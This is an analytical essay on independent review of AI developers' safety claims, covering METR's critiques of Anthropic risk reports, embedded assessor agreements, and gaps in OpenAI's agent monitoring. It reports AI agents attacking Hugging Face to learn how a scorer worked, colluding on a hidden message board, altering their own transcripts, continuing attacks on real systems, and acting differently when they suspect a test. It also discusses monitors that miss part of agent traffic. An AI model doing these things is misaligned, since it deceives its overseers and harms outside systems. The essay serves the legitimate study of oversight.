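In October METR began its questions with a checklist of assumptions it needed Anthropic to confirm. It asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and whether METR could see the model's full written reasoning or only a summary. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

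One of Anthropic's answers to METR was wrong. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the public draft could not have discovered the error, and Anthropic had apparently missed it too.

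METR records which issues the developer's private answers resolved. Before the March review, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first graded the lack of detail about the scan as significant. Anthropic then shared more results, disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and explained that people had briefly checked those. METR lowered the grade to minor.

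In that case readers can follow METR's reasoning, but in others they have to trust it. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped the issue, so the public knows that METR found the explanation satisfactory but not what it was.

A developer's private answers can also weaken its case. One of Anthropic's experiments measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

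### Judging redactions

For the two sabotage reviews, METR saw the text that Anthropic had removed from the public versions. Anthropic (2025) had asked both METR and an internal team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR applied four tests:

1. *Scope:* what kind of information did the developer remove, and how much?
2. *Justification:* is the stated reason accurate?
3. *Balance:* does the redaction strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
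4. *Materiality:* does the missing text bear on any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic made five redactions in March, attributing four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security. METR still accepted all five because publishing the text would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

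The materiality test made more difference in October. Anthropic had removed estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Those estimates mattered to METR's judgment of what Opus 4 could do. METR agreed that the figures should stay secret but asked for a summary, and Anthropic disclosed in the final text that METR had received an estimate.

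These tests apply only to text removed from the report. A fact that Anthropic never put in the draft leaves no redaction to assess, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed only in correspondence. The section METR reviewed in May had no redactions, yet it depended heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey at the centre of the argument.

### The survey of sixteen employees

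Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February devotes five of its roughly hundred pages to automated research and rates the risk "very low". The argument has four steps:

1. A staff survey indicates that Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. The model therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other dangerous fields, so the model cannot automate those either.
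4. A model that cannot fully automate research in any of these fields poses very little risk of this kind.

Anthropic's argument relies mainly on a survey of its staff, because Opus 4.6 had scored close to the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible.

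Anthropic sent direct messages to the five participants who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

METR objected that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 2% chance and someone who saw a 45% chance would have picked the same option. It also objected that Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, and that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the messages.

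The survey form may have steered respondents. Its introduction described the survey as one of Anthropic's main inputs on "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had also learned from its own trials with programmers that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, so staff could overrate the model as easily as underrate it.

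One of the five had not directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the accurate summary was fifteen people who put the chance below 50% and one who did not directly answer.

METR had missed this itself two months earlier, in March, when it criticised the same survey but wrote that all five had changed their answers. It discovered the mistake only when Anthropic gave it more detail about the follow-up. A reviewer who relies on the developer's summary of the evidence can repeat the developer's errors, even while criticising that evidence.

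### What sixteen answers can show

If Anthropic's summary had been right and nobody had answered yes, the survey would give a 95% upper bound of about 17% on the share of relevant staff who would say yes. At that share, the chance that sixteen people picked at random would all say no is 0.83 to the power of 16, or about 5%. If the person who never answered counts as a yes, the bound rises to 26%. The original answers, with five of the sixteen above the lowest option, are consistent with a share from about 11% to 59%.

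All of these figures describe how many people would give a certain answer, but the risk depends on the probability that the model can do the job. If every researcher at Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance, they would all choose "unlikely" and the survey would find zero out of sixteen, even though the staff considered the outcome quite probable. Asking 300 people would reduce the upper bound on the share to 1% but would not fix this problem.

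METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. Changing the answer options would probably help most. But even precise answers from many employees would not be independent measurements, because colleagues who use the same model with the same tools are likely to miss the same things.

### The rest of the May argument

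METR rated five claims. The ratings below come from the updated version of its review, which assumes Anthropic would correct the summary of the survey.

| Claim, in brief | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
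| The risk of catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident in the first claim, it will need fuller reports | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

The developer gave no explicit argument for its claim that AI research is an early indicator for other fields. METR thought the claim was probably true, but wanted evidence such as comparisons between AI and human experts in several fields. METR did not investigate much further because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

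A more serious problem with inferring "very little risk" from "cannot fully automate" is that AI could greatly accelerate research while people still did part of the work. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, one for choosing the direction and nine for engineering, experiments and analysis. If AI could do those nine weeks of work in a day, the project would finish in little more than a week, even though a person still chose the direction. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy covers this case by allowing a doubling of the rate of AI progress to count as crossing the threshold without full automation, if AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. It is unclear whether METR's criticism influenced that wording.

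### Accepting a conclusion but not its evidence

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It would have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues critical. It agreed because it had other evidence, mainly its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data on its abilities, which METR considered helpful but not enough by themselves.

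METR's agreement is evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough reasons to think so when it released the model in February, before anybody had months of public use to look back on. Evidence that the model was safe may be enough for a customer deciding whether to use it, but a regulator deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next decision also needs to know whether the company's reasons were good enough at the time.

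The evidence from public use also has limits. A lack of reports is evidence of what ordinary customers have done with a model, but AI research would probably be automated first inside an AI developer, which might not announce it. METR did see some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for acceleration of AI research. An argument from public use would be harder to make for Model 2, the unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in August, because it has no record of such use.

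METR relied on similar evidence in March, when it said it would have been less confident in its judgment about sabotage if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). A model that was good at hiding sabotage would also cause few visible incidents, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem.

### Better evidence or better wording

During the March review, METR sent Anthropic a draft on February 25 and received a revised report on March 3. METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues, leaving six significant and nine minor ones. It changed its rating of only one of the fifteen claims, moving from "mostly" agreeing to agreeing that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

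Its main objection to that claim was that Anthropic considered little besides reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, although dangerous goals could also arise at other stages of training. The other significant issue was that Anthropic should have stated more clearly, and preferably in a testable form, what abilities a model would need for sabotage. Most of the minor issues concerned unclear or missing reasoning. For example, METR twice asked Anthropic to explain a single unsupported sentence, and once asked it to separate two claims it had combined.

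The March exchange also led Anthropic to publish new information. Anthropic had tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, but it doubted the value of the results and did not report how the model had done. It told METR privately that the model had performed poorly, and later settled the matter by adding information to the report.

In May METR dropped one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to revise the text. The significant issue was that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a no. The minor issue was that Anthropic had left the word "modest" out of its description of the improvements to the model's software, which made the survey sound slightly stronger than it was. The corrections would make the report more accurate but would not add evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do.

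The October review is the best example of a review that improved the evidence, because METR's question led Anthropic to discover something about its own training. The number of issues also fell, from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant. But some of the final twelve were new, so the totals don't show how many of the original problems Anthropic had solved.

These reviews seem to have improved the wording more often than the evidence. Better wording still matters, because a reader told that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold will be more reassured than one told that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up. But a developer can also remove an objection by making its claim vaguer. And the more a reviewer helps to improve a draft, the closer the work comes to consulting, which accountants do not count as assurance.

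METR reduces this problem by publishing its review of the original report alongside the updated one, and recommends that readers use the original (METR, 2026). Reviewers could also help by noting beside each dropped issue whether the developer had supplied new evidence, narrowed the claim or clarified a sentence.

### What METR could not check or did not review

METR often had to rely on Anthropic's good faith. In October, METR could not directly verify the compute estimates it received, and its single interview did little to test the checklist answers. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of either 2026 review.

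The reviews came too late to influence the models' release. The May review appeared nine weeks after METR began work and about three months after Opus 4.6 came out. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, and METR warned readers that its conclusions did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. A late review can still show how well a developer reasons, which is useful if the developer makes the same kind of argument in its next report.

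METR also did not review the February report's two sections on weapons, which together take up 24 pages, nearly five times as many as the section on automated research. Of the four risks Anthropic rated in the report, novel chemical and biological weapons received the least reassuring rating, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". METR is open about this omission, but a customer who hears only that "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report" could easily assume that somebody had checked the claims about weapons.

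The August report may not have had an outside review. In April, Anthropic (2026) had given its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to request one. The Next Web reported that the Trust had not used this power. Mowshowitz (Don't Worry About the Vase) says the same and urges the Trust to use it next time. Anthropic could still have arranged a review itself.

Anthropic aims to have outsiders review its risk reports, but the July version of its policy lists such a review among the measures planned for models that cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold. If it wrongly decides that a model has not, the outside review that might have caught the mistake may not happen. In May, METR had found that the evidence did not adequately support a conclusion that a model had not crossed the threshold.

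### Reviews from public text alone

Mowshowitz reviewed the 186-page August report claim by claim, using only the public text. Anthropic argued that even if a model had bad intentions in a wide range of situations and nobody knew, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. Mowshowitz replies in Don't Worry About the Vase that a developer that has failed to detect such a problem is unlikely to have protected itself against it.

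He also rejects the claim that considering eight routes to sabotage is enough. He argues that if a developer has prepared for eight dangers, its success against them is little evidence of how it would handle one it did not expect. In March, METR had accepted a claim very similar to the one he rejects, and found no significant issues with it. Access to private documents gives a reviewer no advantage on a question of pure reasoning like this one.

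Public reviewers can also compare a report with other published information. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had narrowed its definition of the threshold for novel weapons. When Anthropic argued that its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour, he pointed to attacks during security tests that the company had overlooked.

But he found several of the claims about undetected misalignment hard to evaluate from outside. He also had no chance to check his interpretation with Anthropic, and he apologised for any errors. METR, by contrast, discussed its drafts with the company for weeks.

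The problems that METR found in May show how much depends on access:

| Problem with the argument about Opus 4.6 | What a reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|
| AI could accelerate research without fully automating it | The risk report |
| Anthropic does not explain why AI research is an early indicator | The risk report |
| Five of the sixteen employees first gave a different answer | The system card |
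| The lowest option was anything under 50% | The survey form |
| The wording may have discouraged worrying answers | The survey form |
| One employee never directly answered | Details of the follow-up |

A careful member of the public could have found half of these. Finding the other half, which concern the survey the whole argument depended on, required private documents. Even without those documents, an outsider could have asked what options the employees had and what happened to the five who first disagreed.

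Public reviewers don't need the developer's permission, so the developer can't choose them or limit what they examine. A reviewer with private access could save time by starting from the questions public reviewers have already raised. If the Trust asks for a review of the next risk report, Mowshowitz's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring would be a good place to begin.

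## Examining models and companies from inside

When METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey, it had seen only summaries of the messages in which employees explained their answers. Anyone who reviews a developer's argument relies partly on the developer's account of its own evidence. Inside access reduces that reliance, because the reviewer can run new tests, read what the models wrote and did, question staff and notice what the developer left out.

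### What each kind of access can expose

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors all the AI agents that write code and run experiments for its staff, and that none of them has ever tried to get around its restrictions.

A reviewer with access to the model alone can give it tasks that it can't finish within the rules and count how often it breaks the rules. If it often does, the second claim becomes hard to believe. Similar tests can expose an exaggerated claim about what a model can't do. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

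For this reason reviewers also ask for the model's unedited written reasoning, which sometimes includes remarks that a situation looks artificial. METR (2026) observed a good deal of reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A reviewer who can read this reasoning can catch a developer that reports good behaviour without mentioning that the model had noticed the test. Reviewers may also ask for a version of the model without filters, to find out whether the model itself refuses dangerous requests or the software around it blocks them.

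Transcripts of earlier runs give more direct evidence about the second claim, because they record what the agents did while working for the company. Reviewers can use them to detect a false count of incidents, or an incident report that leaves out the worst part. Reviewers usually need staff to explain what the records mean and which ones are missing. Staff can also say whether the company follows its written procedures.

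None of this would show that the developer monitors *all* its agents. To check that, someone has to read the monitoring code and compare the activity that passes through it with the activity that doesn't.

The deepest access is to the training process, including saved copies of the model from different stages, the training data, and enough computing power to repeat parts of the training. A reviewer needs these to test claims about causes, such as that a model misbehaved only because somebody set up a test wrongly, or that new training has fixed the problem.

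### Four companies at once

Most outside evaluations concern one model around the time of its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead covers four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its technology was advancing. The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16.

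METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (the harmful things agents were able to do), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the companies' safeguards). The evidence came from METR's own tests, the companies' answers, and a separate exercise, begun by an Anthropic employee, in which embedded testers had looked for weaknesses.

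METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop. In a June progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) said that its broad analysis and deep access had let it reach a conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also argued that checking a company periodically is a better way to assess these risks than checking each model on release. An assessment tied to releases would miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

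METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the project, the report is more than 300 pages long. At the top, METR states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That assurance depends on METR's judgment of what was important, and METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were omitted without a note.

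Any participant could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR discloses this, but readers still can't know whether another company started the process and left. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so an insurer could use the public report to judge the general level of risk in early 2026, but not to decide which developer should pay a higher premium.

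### Six days with the Hugging Face records

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their joint investigation. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents received, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or concealed their actions.

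The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all between July 29 and August 16. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had security exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

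The extra visits changed what the investigators could conclude. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how the intruders behaved, but not how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the third visit OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues could then report that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. On the same visit they learned that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

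The investigators also checked whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any reviewer can use this method when two sets of records describe the same events. If all 100 items in a random sample turn up in the second set, the missing share is probably below 3%, because a larger gap would usually have left at least one item without a match. But the sample came from one message board, so it could not reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators found some other channels, though they believe these carried a small minority of the communication.

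The investigators could not read most of the data. Many transcripts contained several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even a transcript of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, would take one person more than 100 hours to read. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days could have finished one such transcript and part of another.

So they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that people did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early draft chart, and in another case invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the important findings.

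Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts raised another problem, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its write-up failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They saw no specific sign that it had lied to them, but they doubted they would have noticed. Reviewers could reduce this risk by giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model, if the developer allows it, and reading the passages where the two models disagree.

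Six days were enough to establish much of what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. The agreed scope excluded that question, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, and an intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure that continued after July 13. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations of such incidents to trace the behaviour to its origin in training and assess whether the planned remedies would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

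The investigators also couldn't run new experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes one such experiment, in which researchers would repeat the task after telling the model that OpenAI staff were watching closely. If the model then misbehaved less, that would be evidence that it knew the staff would object. Restricting access to a model that has taken part in an attack is a reasonable precaution, but a developer could keep a copy available to investigators in a secure environment.

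### Checking whether the monitors see everything

Two other outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, were already at OpenAI when the Hugging Face investigation began. From July 21 to August 11, they tested the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but that OpenAI had someone accompany them and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

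An estimated 75% to 94% of traffic from agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The system therefore could not monitor the remaining 6% to 25%, even if it worked perfectly on the rest.

A developer in that position could truthfully announce that its monitors had found no sabotage, and readers couldn't tell how much activity had gone unmonitored. Testing the model wouldn't reveal the gap either. The percentage also doesn't translate directly into a risk. If an agent misbehaved at random, up to a quarter of its bad actions would fall outside the system, but an agent that could tell which activity was unmonitored might keep all of them there.

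The researchers also found several weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI had received the full 61-page report, and a board member with access to it could ask about each weakness. Customers can learn from the summary that the monitoring had gaps, but they would need a second review to know whether OpenAI has closed them.

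### The incident Anthropic missed

Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 transcripts found the three incidents it disclosed that month but missed a fourth, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) explained in September that it had used AI agents to find the tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and that the agents had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found that set, which included the fourth incident, in August while assembling records to share with METR.

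Rereading the original 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed the incident, because it wasn't in any of them. To find out whether a count is complete, a reviewer has to start with a list that the search did not produce, such as invoices from the company that built the tests or computing logs for every test run. The reviewer can then check whether each item on that list appears among the transcripts the developer searched. In this case, preparing the records for an outsider revealed the gap, so METR did not have to find it.

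Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much better evidence than the July search, but finding four known cases is a weak test of a search method. A method that detects 80% of such incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, and one that detects only half would find them all about 6% of the time. Anthropic's staff also knew what the four incidents looked like when they ran the search. A reviewer could test the method better by hiding a few dozen realistic, invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the method finds.

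The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale. It adds that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it. A regulator that wants complete reports may therefore also need to require developers to look for incidents and to keep the records needed to find them.

The September assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July the company had described them as closer to operational failures, because somebody had left the tests connected to the internet and the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic now regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what it wrote. The company attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing,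 and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

Experiments on the models contributed to this change, as did a closer reading of the transcripts. Anthropic edited the evidence in front of Claude Mythos 5 and restarted it from various points in its transcript. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding context. Those copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system.

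The unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real, which Anthropic cited in July as one of the differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. But in similar reruns, the model carried on with the attack most of the time. Someone with only the original transcript would have credited the model with restraint, when it may have stopped by chance.

These are still a developer's findings about its own models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR's access includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR can therefore test whether there were only four serious incidents and whether Anthropic has now explained the behaviour correctly.

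### The November 2026 agreements

An *embedded assessor* is an outside reviewer who works inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give such assessors "employee-level" access. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
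|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and saved training versions, training data, monitoring records, some staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
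| Goodfire | How models work internally as they train, to find and correct faults | Internal models and systems |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people work at OpenAI for four months, the longest of the projects whose length is public. The team will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

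The last two claims are linked, because if OpenAI could not detect the relevant reasoning, a lack of known attempts would be weak evidence that models had made none. The same is true of any internal use that the monitoring system did not cover, so Apollo would do well to start with the gaps that METR and Redwood's researchers found in the summer.

METR will be free to set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and to look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that this examination is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also calls for analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misbehaviour. A second, broader METR review of OpenAI's monitoring depends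 on the two agreeing on its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, that will examine the tests themselves. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a longer project in early 2027. The Anthropic case shows why examining tests is worthwhile. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour, and that it had never tested a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and set a task with no permitted solution. Someone reviewing a developer's full set of tests might notice a gap like that before an incident exposes it.

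Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its work will mainly be for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. This work could make the models safer, but accountants would probably call it consulting, so customers should not count it as a fourth independent check.

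Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts the agreements with METR's view in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

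Developers have reason to be cautious, since an assessor could later take valuable secrets to a rival. But that risk better justifies controls on what information assessors can take away than limits on which employees they can speak to. An employee left off the interview list may be the one who knows about a training run or a set of logs that the assessors have never heard of.

The limits may also affect what the assessors can conclude. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A regulator or insurer would still need someone else to check this.

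### What access does not settle

A reviewer inside a company still sees only a selection of the evidence. Suppose two of a developer's twenty training runs produced serious misbehaviour. A reviewer who examines five runs picked at random has a 45% chance of including at least one of those two. If the developer picks the five, the chance can be zero. A clear rule, such as "the largest run so far" in METR's agreement, makes it harder for the developer to steer the choice than a vague one, such as "a representative run". Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

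More access doesn't fully solve the problem of models that behave differently when tested. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have held back on the real internet or convinced themselves that it was simulated too.

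Training can make this harder to judge. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until its monitors stop raising alarms, the model may have learned either to behave better or to evade the monitors. METR considers it impossible to tell which from ordinary pre-release tests, because that requires deep access to the company's systems. Groups of agents add another complication. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who works on AI evaluations, told NPR that results vary for more reasons when testers move from a single model to several interacting ones.

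Records of real work can help, because a model has less reason to suspect a test, but they may not be reliable either. In the Hugging Face case, agents found a way to alter their transcripts, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 misrepresented some of what an agent had done. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators should therefore compare transcripts with at least one record that the agents could not change.

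Findings also age quickly. When METR and Redwood's researchers published their summary in October, it described OpenAI's monitoring as of three months earlier, and OpenAI had been expanding the system during the review. The Frontier Risk Report came out in May, two months after the period it covered had ended. In it, METR warned that rogue deployments would probably become substantially more robust in the coming months. By July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were cooperating without permission. This didn't meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because people had launched the agents for a test, but an insurer relying on the May findings would have had good reason to ask for newer ones.

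METR has since listed a second assessment exercise, dated August to October 2026. If such findings remain useful for six months after an assessment but take two months to publish, a company that arranges one assessment a year would leave its readers without current findings for eight months out of twelve.

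## Protecting the reviewer's independence

A reviewer who works inside a developer's offices needs the developer's permission to come back. This gives the reviewer a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for a favour. Developers can influence a review in several other ways. Most have legitimate uses, so readers have to look for small signs that the influence affected the result.

### Six ways to influence a review

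| Channel | What a developer can do | What a reader may see in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Pick a lenient reviewer, or reject individual staff | No account of who chose the reviewers or whom the developer turned down |
| Pay | Offer fees, free computing or the prospect of more work | No statement of who paid, or of other services the reviewer sells to the company |
| Access | Withhold a model, a set of records or an employee | Conclusions about "the materials provided", with no list of refused requests |
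| Timing | Allow too few days, or start the review after release | Small samples, open questions, or findings about a model that customers no longer use |
| Publication | Redact, delay or block the report | Conclusions without evidence, or an announced review that never appears |
| Future jobs | Hire the reviewers or buy their organisation | Usually nothing, unless the reviewers disclose it |

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce must get the company's approval for each person it sends. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are sensible grounds for turning someone down, but unless the report listed refusals, readers wouldn't know if OpenAI had rejected the most sceptical candidate.

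Reviewers who have to ask for access may also find it harder to argue about anything else. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in what they could see. In December, EconoTimes reported that Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed its four-month project. Apollo could say this publicly because its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work.

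The prospect of being hired or acquired by the developer is the hardest influence on a reviewer to detect. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but other evaluators may now hope for a similar offer. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period that only kept assessors from joining a rival would protect OpenAI's secrets, but it would have to cover jobs at OpenAI to protect readers of the assessments as well.

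### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence that a reviewer's terms of work affect its findings comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where highly polluting industrial plants must file a yearly audit of their emissions with the regulator. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement with 473 plants.

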